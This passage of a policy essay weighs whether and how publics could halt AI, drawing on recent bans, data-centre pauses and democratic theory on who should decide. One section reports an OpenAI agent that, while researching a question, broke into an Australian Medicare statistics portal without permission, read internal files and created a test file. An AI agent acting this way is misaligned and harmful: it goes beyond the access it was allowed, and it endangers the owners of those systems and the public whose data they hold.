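*Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the same block, found that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7 per cent immediately afterwards in one sample. That figure includes people who got round the block, so it understates the effect on those who lost access. If a fifth of users got round it and lost no productivity, the fall among the rest would have been about 10.9 per cent, and if half did, 17.4 per cent.

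It is therefore unclear whether the block harmed Italy much. Even if it were clear, we could infer little about the effects of a block today, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was four months old and few firms had built their work around it. ChatGPT has been available in Italy again since then. In January 2025 the same authority ordered a block on the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot, again over personal data. But DeepSeek had published its model's weights, so an Italian with a powerful enough computer could still download and run the model.

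### Bans in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain AI practices since February 2025. For example, employers and schools may not use AI to read the emotions of workers or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may use AI to build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. The bans also apply to foreign companies that sell in the Union. They don't stop anyone from training more capable models, and they don't cover military uses or uses outside the Union.

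An amendment that took effect in July 2026 bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December. It also postpones the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

These bans complicate the within-borders measure, because no member state controls them. If most Danes decided that schools should be allowed to read pupils' emotions, the Danish parliament couldn't lift the ban. Lifting it would take a proposal from the European Commission, a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65 per cent of the Union's population. Danes have some influence over each of these, but much less than they have over a Danish law.

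China's rules on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. That month, the South China Morning Post reported in "ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom" that the two companies, among the country's largest technology firms, were disabling these agents to comply. Frontier training continued, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 the same month. The companies' response suggests that the Chinese state firmly controls domestic AI services, but it doesn't show whether the Chinese public had any influence over the rules.

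### Pauses on data centres in Texas and New York

Two American states have come closer to a popular halt, after anger over data centres led their governors to act. Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026) cites a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed building data centres in their own communities. Opponents complain mostly about electricity bills, water and noise, so many of them may not want to halt AI.

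In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of planned data centres on 3 August 2026. On the same day ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, stopped approving power for new data centres of 75 megawatts or more. In September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that the agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, but there was no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its pause.

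Texas already had at least 335 data centres operating, according to KERA News' *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026), and the pauses did not close them. ERCOT's pause also did not cover new sites that generate their own power, or places outside its grid such as El Paso, where companies have built several large data centres. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that campaigners found some construction permits still going through during the permit pause. The permitting agency then shut down its automated filing system and made developers apply on paper. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that the agency granted an air pollution permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre soon after the permit pause ended.

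The effect of the Texas pauses on building is also easy to exaggerate. In August, more than 1,800 projects were waiting for a grid connection, and together they had requested more than five times as much power as Texas has ever used at once. ERCOT has since excluded 373 of them, which account for almost two thirds of that power, from its first group study. The chair of the state's utility commission had said in June that much of the demand would never arrive. A fair estimate of the pauses' effect would count only the projects that developers would otherwise have built.

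On 3 November Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. Her win may be a sign of popular influence over data centres in Texas, but people vote for a governor for many reasons, and Abbott had ordered a pause too.

New York's pause on large data centres probably stopped less than its wording suggests. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul halted, for up to a year, new permits for data centres that use 50 megawatts or more. The state's 148 existing data centres could keep operating, and AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026) reports that the largest kind had mostly been built elsewhere. Still, there were projects to stop. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reports that in May very large power users, including data centres, were waiting to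 connect more than 12 gigawatts of demand to the grid. One data-centre operator told Reuters that the pause would probably push investment out of the state.

Maine's legislature passed a similar pause in April, but the governor vetoed it because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had struggled since its mill closed. Nothing suggests that Maine couldn't have enforced the pause.

### Foreign AI inside the border

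In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) got into an Australian government server without permission while researching a question OpenAI had given it about public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June, Australian time. It read some of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

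An OpenAI agent hacked Australia's Medicare web portal, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, describes the impact as "relatively minor". A ban on AI in Australia's public services would not have prevented the breach, because no public servant was using the agent. Australia's existing law against unauthorised computer access did not prevent it either.

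Anyone using the within-borders measure has to decide whether it counts as AI use inside Australia when an American company's AI agents go through Australian files. If it does, part of what happens inside Australia's borders depends on how that company supervises its agents, and Australians have much less influence over that than over their own ministries. If it doesn't, Australia could get a perfect score even while this was happening.

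The breach also weakens the claim that events at home are easy to observe. The Australian government's systems didn't detect it. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, almost twelve weeks after it happened. The email then sat for nearly 36 hours in an inbox meant for tips from the public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, though there would be no record of any that went unnoticed.

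Australia still has some options. The minister responsible has asked for the portal's data to move to a better-protected site, and the government may introduce an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI also would not want to lose its Australian customers. But these options either protect Australian computers or put pressure on a foreign company, and an Australian halt to AI would do neither.

Foreign AI can also affect a country through trade. In The Korea Times' *Mapping AI resistance*, the Oxford scholar Carl Benedikt Frey argues that AI helps novices more than experts and makes it easier to move office work abroad. An accountant at one of the four largest firms earns $76,000 in New York and $3,000 in Cairo. The law firm Clifford Chance has cut a tenth of its business services staff in London, citing AI, and moved work to India. If Britain banned AI in accounting and law, clients could send more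 of this work to countries where people use it. Parliament could extend the ban to imported services, but an inspector in London would struggle to tell whether someone in Cairo had used a chatbot.

### Being able to halt and being able to bear it

A country can halt AI if its laws would actually stop it, and can bear the halt if its people would still want it after living with the losses it causes. The difference matters most when other countries carry on with AI, because those losses then tend to grow each year.

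Frey illustrates this with two older cases. In Britain, Parliament responded to the Luddites by making machine-breaking a capital offence, the army put down the riots, and the country went on to industrialise. In China, craft guilds kept machines out of cotton, silk and other trades until about 1900. Frey cites the economists Klaus Desmet, Avner Greif and Stephen Parente, who see the guilds' power as a key reason China didn't industrialise alongside Europe, though he accepts there were many others. On this account, the guilds' success in halting mechanisation harmed the country for generations.

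Neither the Luddites nor the Chinese guilds expressed a national wish. Few British men could vote in 1812, and the guilds spoke for craftsmen rather than for the people who bought their cloth. The guilds score far higher than the Luddites on how far each group got its way at home, but Britain became much richer, so a high score doesn't mean that people are better off.

The cost of abstaining from AI depends on how much faster other countries grow because of it. Suppose a country that halts AI grows by 2 per cent a year. If AI would have raised its growth to 3 per cent, the halt leaves its income 9 per cent lower after ten years and 25 per cent lower after thirty. If AI would have raised growth to 7 per cent, income is 38 per cent lower after ten years. Many voters might accept a 9 per cent loss in return for safety, but it's hard to imagine them accepting 38 per cent. No one knows which growth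 rate is closer to the truth, and the Italian studies are of little help in judging a loss that builds up over decades.

The type of halt also matters. Keeping AI out of criminal trials would do a country very little harm and wouldn't affect its exporters. A ban on all AI at work would put most of its firms at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. A ban on frontier training falls in between, since firms could still use existing models. But a country with leading developers would lose a large industry and perhaps some of its military strength.

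The within-borders measure almost entirely misses how other countries' choices affect what a country's people vote for. Suppose a country halts AI, watches its rivals grow richer for ten years, and then votes to end the halt. Its laws followed its people's wishes at the start and at the end, so it scores perfectly throughout. Yet most of its people may still think the world would be better without AI. They may have given up on the halt only because other countries didn't stop, and may still want one if the others joined.

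### Dahl's dilemma

The American political scientist Robert Dahl described a more general version of this problem in "A Democratic Dilemma" (Political Science Quarterly, 1994). The citizens of a small political unit can have a large say in its decisions, but the unit may be unable to do much about the things that matter most to them. A larger unit can deal with more of those things, but each citizen has less say in its decisions.

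For most of history, people thought that popular government worked only on a small scale. In a 1999 lecture at the University of Siena, Dahl dated this belief from about 500 BCE to the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. He noted that Rome largely kept the institutions of a city-state after it expanded far beyond one, although they were unsuitable for participation by its many new citizens.

The data-centre disputes fit Dahl's description well. Oneonta, a small city in New York State, has banned building data centres. Its residents have a great deal of say over that decision, but it barely affects AI. The state's pause affects the industry somewhat more, but each Oneonta resident had a much smaller part in it. A federal ban would affect the industry a great deal, but each resident would have only a tiny part in that decision.

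Voting theory gives a rough idea of how quickly one person's say shrinks as the number of voters grows. If N people vote and each is equally likely to choose either side, the chance that one vote decides the result is about 0.8/√N.

| Number of voters | Chance that one vote decides |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 125 |
| 10 million | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 40,000 |

A vote among a billion people is thus only ten times less likely to be decided by one person than a vote among 10 million, even though it has a hundred times as many voters. Suppose a country of 10 million voters can delay the world's AI by one week, while a vote of a billion people could delay it by ten years. The larger vote gives each person about 50 times as much expected influence over the delay, because ten years is about 520 times as long as a week. But somebody who cares only about whether a chatbot marks her children's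 homework has more say in the smaller vote, because a country can decide that as well as the world can.

In real elections voters don't behave like tossed coins, and a single vote is much less likely to matter when one side is far ahead. The dilemma also has exceptions. A small country that makes equipment every chipmaker needs may be able to slow AI more than a large country without such an industry. And in a large country whose government ignores public opinion, people have no say and gain little from the country's size.

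### Four countries, two measures

The table gives both measures for four invented countries. In the first three, a change in public opinion raises the chance of a halt by 50 percentage points, and a halt ends 80 per cent of AI use at home, so their people's within-borders influence is 0.4. The equipment supplier's halt also includes a refusal to deliver to chipmakers, and the leading developer's halt also includes a ban on training.

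The global score is the expected delay to frontier AI after two years. In the earlier examples, the supplier's refusal delays AI by 6 months and the leader's halt delays it by 15.5 months. Their scores are half that, 3 and 7.75 months, because a change in public opinion makes the halt only 50 percentage points more likely. In the fourth country, people want AI to continue and it does, but their government would have allowed it whatever they thought.

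| Country | Influence over AI use at home | Influence over the world's frontier | Do its people get what they want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small country without AI firms | 0.4 | 0 months | At home, if the halt passes |
| Equipment supplier | 0.4 | 3 months | At home, if the halt passes, and a delay abroad |
| Leading developer | 0.4 | About 8 months | At home, if the halt passes, and a longer delay abroad |
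| Country whose wish matches what happens anyway | 0 | 0 months | Yes, at home and abroad |

An observer who used only the within-borders measure would think that the first three publics had equal influence. She might credit the people of the small country with controlling AI, even though the systems that worry them would improve as fast as ever. She would also miss that the supplier's people could delay AI everywhere if they were willing to put their main industry at risk.

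The small country and the fourth country look the same on the global measure alone, since both score zero. But people in the small country can probably get AI out of their children's schools if they want to. The fourth country's government ignores its people but happens to agree with them, so they would notice being ignored only if they changed their minds.

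## Whose preferences ought to count?

Imagine a world of a billion people. Countries A, B and C have 100 million people each, and companies in all three train frontier AI. The other 700 million people live in countries that can't train it. In A, 70 per cent of people want a worldwide halt to frontier training. In B and C, 35 per cent do, and in the rest of the world, 55 per cent do.

If only A's people vote, the halt wins easily. If the people of A, B and C vote together, it loses by 160 million to 140 million. If the whole world votes, it wins again, with 52.5 per cent. Nobody's opinion changes between votes, so the result depends only on who may vote.

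Deciding democratically who may take part in a vote would require an earlier vote, and somebody would have to decide who takes part in that one too, and so on forever. The American political theorist Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem in a 1983 essay, and concluded that democracy cannot solve it. Arrhenius, in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, replies that Whelan overlooks the difference between democracy as a method of making decisions and democracy as an ideal. Although the method cannot start without voters, an ideal, such as that people should have influence over what happens to them, may imply who those voters should be.

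### Everyone whom the decision affects

One popular ideal is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political theorist Robert Goodin defended a sweeping version in "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007). He argued that we can't give votes only to the people a decision actually affects, because who is affected depends on how the vote turns out. If B continues training and causes an accident, people in A may die. If B halts, patients in B may wait longer for a cure. Goodin would therefore include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

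Other theorists resist this step. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends the narrower rule against Goodin's charge of incoherence. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby (2020) note that any full version must specify whether actual, probable or possible effects count. The choice may matter less than usual for frontier AI. If the danger is real, it extends to everyone, so the whole world would vote and the halt in the example would win.

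However, being affected by a decision doesn't always seem to entitle someone to a vote on it. In *Thesis Proposal Review*, a seminar abstract from the Australian National University, Sherlock bets Mycroft £500 that Mary will accept John's offer of marriage. Mary's answer will affect Sherlock, but he has no right to help her choose it. The abstract proposes to revise the principle rather than abandon it, and the natural revision is to count only some interests. An investor in C who has bet his savings on chip companies is in much the same position as Sherlock, but a woman in A who might die in an accident at B's data centre is not.

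There is also no prospect of a world election on AI. Goodin saw this difficulty and suggested international law as a substitute. In an essay in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman, 2022), he adds that national electorates used to approximate his principle fairly well, because people mostly affected their neighbours. Now that people can easily affect others far away, he thinks the same reasoning supports extending the vote beyond national borders. He recalls Robert Dahl's story of a Latin American friend who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much. Dahl told his readers not to dismiss this idea as absurd, though it plainly troubled him.

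### More say for people with more at stake

If everyone affected has an equal vote, many people who would barely notice the result can outvote a smaller number whose lives depend on it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), propose giving people power in proportion to their stakes, meaning how far the options differ in their effect on a person's interests. Strong feelings alone don't give someone a larger stake. Equal votes are then the special case in which everybody's stakes are about equal, as they roughly are in a national election. They think the principle explains why towns decide local matters and why the world needs some kind of world government for matters that affect everyone.

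They prove a simple theorem about it. Let I(x) be how well a person fares under option x, and let f be a function that can give extra importance to people who are badly off. In a vote between x and y, that person's vote has the weight

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the option with the higher total of f across all voters always wins, because each vote is weighted by how much the voter stands to gain or lose.

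Suppose f is the square root. A rich person who falls from 100 to 81 loses 1 on this scale (from 10 to 9), and a poor person who rises from 9 to 16 gains 1 (from 3 to 4). Their votes have equal weight, even though the rich person loses 19 points and the poor person gains only 7. A poor country hoping for cheap medicine would therefore have more say than the size of the benefit alone would give it.

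Among A, B and C alone, the halt loses by 140 million votes to 160 million when all votes count equally. If votes are weighted by stakes, and people in A have three times as much at stake as people in B and C, the halt wins by 280 million weighted votes to 220 million. It wins whenever the stakes in A are more than one and a half times as high as in B and C.

Somebody has to measure the stakes, which is difficult when people disagree about the danger itself. Critics have also asked why anyone would need to vote if the stakes were known. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that a person's stakes are how much she will gain or lose, and her vote is still needed to show which option is better for her. Allocating votes by stakes works better for a new road, where it is obvious who lives nearby, than for AI. If frontier training might kill everyone, people in all three countries have roughly equal stakes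 and the halt loses. If there is hardly any danger, the people with most at stake may be patients in B and C. Officials would have to settle much of the argument about risk before they could allocate the votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer the principle as a general guideline and don't expect exact calculations, but with AI people disagree even about the rough size of the stakes.

Unequal votes may also be objectionable in themselves, because they seem to rank some people above others. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* quotes the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who holds that a procedure that gives anyone a say should give everyone an equal one. The paper argues that unequal weights don't create a hierarchy when they match differences in how much people have at stake. That seems right if the weights change from one question to the next, since A's people could have extra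 votes on this question and fewer on another. It would be less reassuring if the same countries always got more votes.

### Everyone whom the law coerces

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, relies on a narrower principle. Coercion subjects one person to the will of another, so a state must give everyone it coerces by force or the threat of force, citizen or not, a chance to take part in making the rules. Border guards turn back and deport foreigners, so Abizadeh concludes that foreigners should have a say in how a country controls its borders, or at least in whether its citizens may control them alone.

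By this principle, A's people may ban training in A without asking anyone else, because the ban coerces only people in A. An enforced worldwide halt would also coerce people in B and C, so they would be entitled to a say in it. But B's companies don't coerce anyone in A by training AI, even if the training is dangerous, so A's people are not entitled to a say in whether B continues. The principle therefore protects people who want to continue training AI much better than people who want to stop it.

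In *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), David Miller distinguishes coercing people from merely preventing them from doing something. Prevention closes off one option and may leave many others, so it need not undermine a person's autonomy or entitle her to a vote. In one of his examples, Jane tells Peter that she won't eat with him if he chooses a particular Thai restaurant. Peter loses the option of eating there with her, but she hasn't coerced him. A treaty that only forbids frontier training would likewise leave people in B with many other options.

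Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, changes the example so that Jane threatens to kill or imprison Peter if he goes there. Peter can still eat somewhere else, but Jane is now plainly coercing him. Abizadeh adds that a law against murder threatens even people who would never commit one, and that Miller's view would exempt a vast number of ordinary laws from needing democratic approval. This reply is convincing for a halt that treaty members would enforce by bombing data centres, as the draft by Scher and colleagues allows as a last resort. It is less convincing for a halt that B could refuse by giving up some trade.

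How long a halt lasts might also matter. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* argues against Abizadeh that a state needs democratic approval only from people it coerces involuntarily and indefinitely. A permanent halt that B never accepted would meet both conditions, but a five-year pause might not.

The principle's failure to account for danger is harder to fix. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties in even the best version of the principle, and suggest treating it as one part of the principle that everyone affected should have a say. A defender could reply that B owes A's people protection rather than votes, because B isn't trying to control what they do. But someone would then have to decide how much protection is enough.

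### Each people for itself

Under self-determination, the arrangement closest to existing practice, each people decides for its own country, so A may halt while B and C continue. In *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, Song (2012) defends the state as the right boundary for the electorate because states secure the rights that make citizens political equals, and because fellow citizens usually have some of the solidarity that democracy depends on. An electorate that changed with every question would have trouble providing either. One group would vote on frontier training and another on AI in A's courts, and the members of each group might never vote together again.

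Abizadeh objects that an appeal to self-determination assumes what it needs to prove, namely which group of people is the "self". He also examines several arguments for having borders and finds that most don't give a country the right to control its borders alone. One of these arguments is that decisions should belong to the smallest political unit that can handle them effectively. By that argument, A would decide on AI in its own courts, but a body larger than A, B or C would decide on frontier training, because none of them can control it alone.

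Self-determination can also fail by its own standard. If B's people choose to continue and an accident kills people in A, they have in effect decided something for A. *Defining the demos* suggests a way to address this without enlarging the electorate. One person's freedom normally stops short of injuring others, and the same limit could apply to a whole people, so B could do as it liked with AI as long as it didn't injure anyone outside. This is probably the most attractive of these proposals, since it needs no world election or table of voting weights. But it requires a way to tell when B is injuring A, and B might only ever expose A to a risk.

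### Imposing a risk and withholding a benefit

If B and C continue, they expose A to a danger that most of A's people refused. If the whole world halts, people in B and C lose benefits they wanted, perhaps new medicines or higher incomes. Many people think imposing the danger is worse, because we have a stronger duty not to harm others than to help them. For example, a company that poisons a river does something worse than one that declines to build a hospital.

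A world halt is only partly a case of declining to help, though. If A stops its own training and B therefore has fewer American-style models to buy or copy, A has only withheld something. If A and its allies force B to stop training, they prevent B's people from helping themselves, which is more like seizing a medicine than refusing to share one. Such interference can still be justified. A town may forbid a man to store explosives next to a school even if he depends on the income. But his loss still matters, and it would matter much more if he needed the explosives to save his own children.

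Suppose a five-year halt would delay medicines that would save 200,000 lives a year in B and C, or a million over the five years. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that A would get none of these medicines, that continuing carries some chance of killing everyone in the three countries, and that the halt would remove this danger rather than postpone it. B and C together have 200 million people, so they can expect to save more of their own lives by continuing if the chance is below 0.5 per cent. Across all 300 million people, halting can be expected to save more lives if the chance is above 0.33 per cent. If the chance is between those figures, B and C have good reason to continue for their own people's sake, but the three countries together would expect fewer deaths if they stopped.

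Someone who thinks imposing a risk is worse than withholding a benefit could count each expected death in A double. Halting would then be better at any risk above 0.25 per cent, so the moral distinction changes the answer only for risks between 0.25 and 0.33 per cent. If the risk is nearer to the 5 per cent that many researchers give for human extinction, a million lives is too few to change the answer. If it is one in a million, halting is worse even with the double counting. Disagreement about the facts is probably more important here than disagreement about morals.

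Nobody could live with a rule against imposing any risk on others, since every driver puts pedestrians in some danger. Most people accept this partly because the risk is small and partly because those who bear it usually also benefit from roads. A's people would get some benefit from B's AI too, even if they dislike how B got it. Compensation also matters. B could pay A for lost jobs but not for a catastrophe that left no survivors to compensate. The losses from a halt are easier to share. Countries that wanted one could contribute to medical research in those that didn't, much as the ozone treaty's fund paid for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, though this wouldn't help a patient who died before the research succeeded.

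Treating each country as a single person also overlooks the minority within each. The 35 per cent in B and C who want a halt bear a risk they refused, and the 30 per cent in A who don't want one would lose benefits if AI were halted.

### What international law would add

International law already treats these two kinds of loss differently. States have no general duty to benefit each other's citizens, but they do have a duty to prevent serious harm across borders. The classic case is the Trail smelter in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal ruled that no state may let people use its territory in a way that causes serious injury from fumes in another state, when there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The tribunal limited the smelter's fumes but let it keep operating.

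In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, drafted articles on preventing harm that crosses borders. They cover otherwise lawful activities, including those with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". Many people would describe frontier AI training that way. Under the articles, the state where the activity takes place must assess the risk, notify and consult the states it endangers, and take all appropriate measures to prevent or minimise the harm. In their consultations, the states must also weigh the activity's social and economic advantages. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice confirmed that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment.

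If this duty covers frontier AI, A could demand that B assess the danger, share what it found and impose real safeguards. That is more than self-determination alone would give A's people, but A could not demand a halt merely because its voters wanted one. The articles don't give an endangered state a veto, and B may go ahead after consulting A as long as it takes A's interests into account.

The duty might not cover AI very well, either. The draft articles deal with harm through physical consequences, which would include an epidemic or an explosion but not the loss of office jobs. Governments have never turned them into a treaty. The tribunal in the smelter case could examine damaged crops, whereas A would be complaining about harm that hadn't happened yet. Neither the United States nor China accepts the International Court's general jurisdiction, so A probably couldn't take either to court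 over AI without that country's consent.

### The rule that operates by default

Regardless of these principles, training currently continues as long as any capable state wants it to, no matter how many people the decision affects or coerces or how much they have at stake.

This also differs from self-determination, though the two may look alike. Self-determination gives all peoples the same right, including the 700 million people in countries that can't train frontier AI. By default, those people have no say over whether training continues, and neither do A's people once A has stopped.

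One argument for letting capable states decide is that they know the most about AI. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject expertise as a basis for power, because knowing how to achieve a goal doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests. They think experts should have influence by persuading voters. They also class threats and bribes as illegitimate sources of influence, so a state's ability to do damage doesn't entitle it to decide either.

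Another argument is that B's companies built their systems with their own money. Ownership gives B's people a claim to the profits and some claim to be left alone. But it wouldn't give them a right to endanger people in A, just as owning a chemical plant doesn't give someone the right to run it however they like.

A more serious argument for the default rule is that it helps keep the peace. A rule that ignored the wishes of powerful states would probably fail, and trying to enforce it might start a war. In 1945 the founders of the United Nations gave five powers a veto on the Security Council, largely because those powers would not have joined without one. By the same reasoning, a halt that B and C reject may be worse than no halt. This is a good reason to seek their agreement, and perhaps to offer them generous terms, but it does not show that nobody else's wishes ought to count. The same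 argument would also apply to any armed group strong enough to cause trouble. It gives other countries a reason to take the default rule into account, but it does not justify the rule.

### Who people say should decide

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll asked 2,000 American adults who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that the top three answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with the technology companies that develop AI fourth. The 15 per cent of respondents who knew least about what AI can already do put the companies first.

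Americans therefore seem fairly willing to let an international body decide, even though their own country leads in AI. But they mostly chose scientists, who have expertise but no mandate from the world's people, so the result doesn't show that Americans would accept being outvoted by foreigners. The survey also counted preferences from only one capable state, so it can't settle who should decide for everyone.

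Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* has the wider sample, covering 25 countries in early 2025. A median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. The United States and China, whose wishes chiefly decide whether frontier training continues, were the two least trusted. EU citizens account for only part of the European Union's lead, since the median in countries outside it was 48 per cent. The ratings partly reflect general opinion of each power rather than views on AI, because people who like a country are more likely to trust it as a regulator. Pew did not survey people in China, so the figures leave out the public that might trust China most.

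In most countries people trusted their own country to regulate AI. The share who did was 89 per cent in India and 74 per cent in Indonesia, but only 22 per cent in Greece. Americans were split, with 44 per cent trusting their country and 47 per cent not. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites an Ipsos survey in which 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country Ipsos surveyed.

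This seems to give modest support to letting each people decide for itself, but people can trust their government to regulate AI well without thinking that it alone has the right to. An Indian could trust the Indian government completely and still want a say in what American companies do.

### Whose preferences a measure should vary

Each view about who ought to count picks out a different group whose preferences a measure of influence should change.

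| Who ought to count | Whose preferences to vary | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone whom the decision affects | Everyone's in the world, counted equally | A ten-point rise in support for a halt should matter seven times as much in the rest of the world as in A, because seven times as many people live there |
| People in proportion to their stakes | Everyone's in the world, weighted by stake | If stakes are three times as high in A as in B, a ten-point rise in A should matter three times as much as one in B |
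| Everyone whom the law coerces | Those of the people under the law in question | A's people for a ban in A, and everyone it binds for an enforced world halt |
| Each people for itself | One country's at a time | A's people for AI in A, and B's people for AI in B |

A researcher who varied only the preferences of states capable of frontier training would learn who has power over that training now. The researcher would need a further argument to show that anyone else had lost a say they ought to have.

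The rule that no people may injure another needs a different test, which is whether B would act differently if A's people refused to accept the risk. The rule protects A's people from serious harm whatever B's voters want, so B's preferences shouldn't affect the result. A's preferences matter only because its people could agree to accept the risk.
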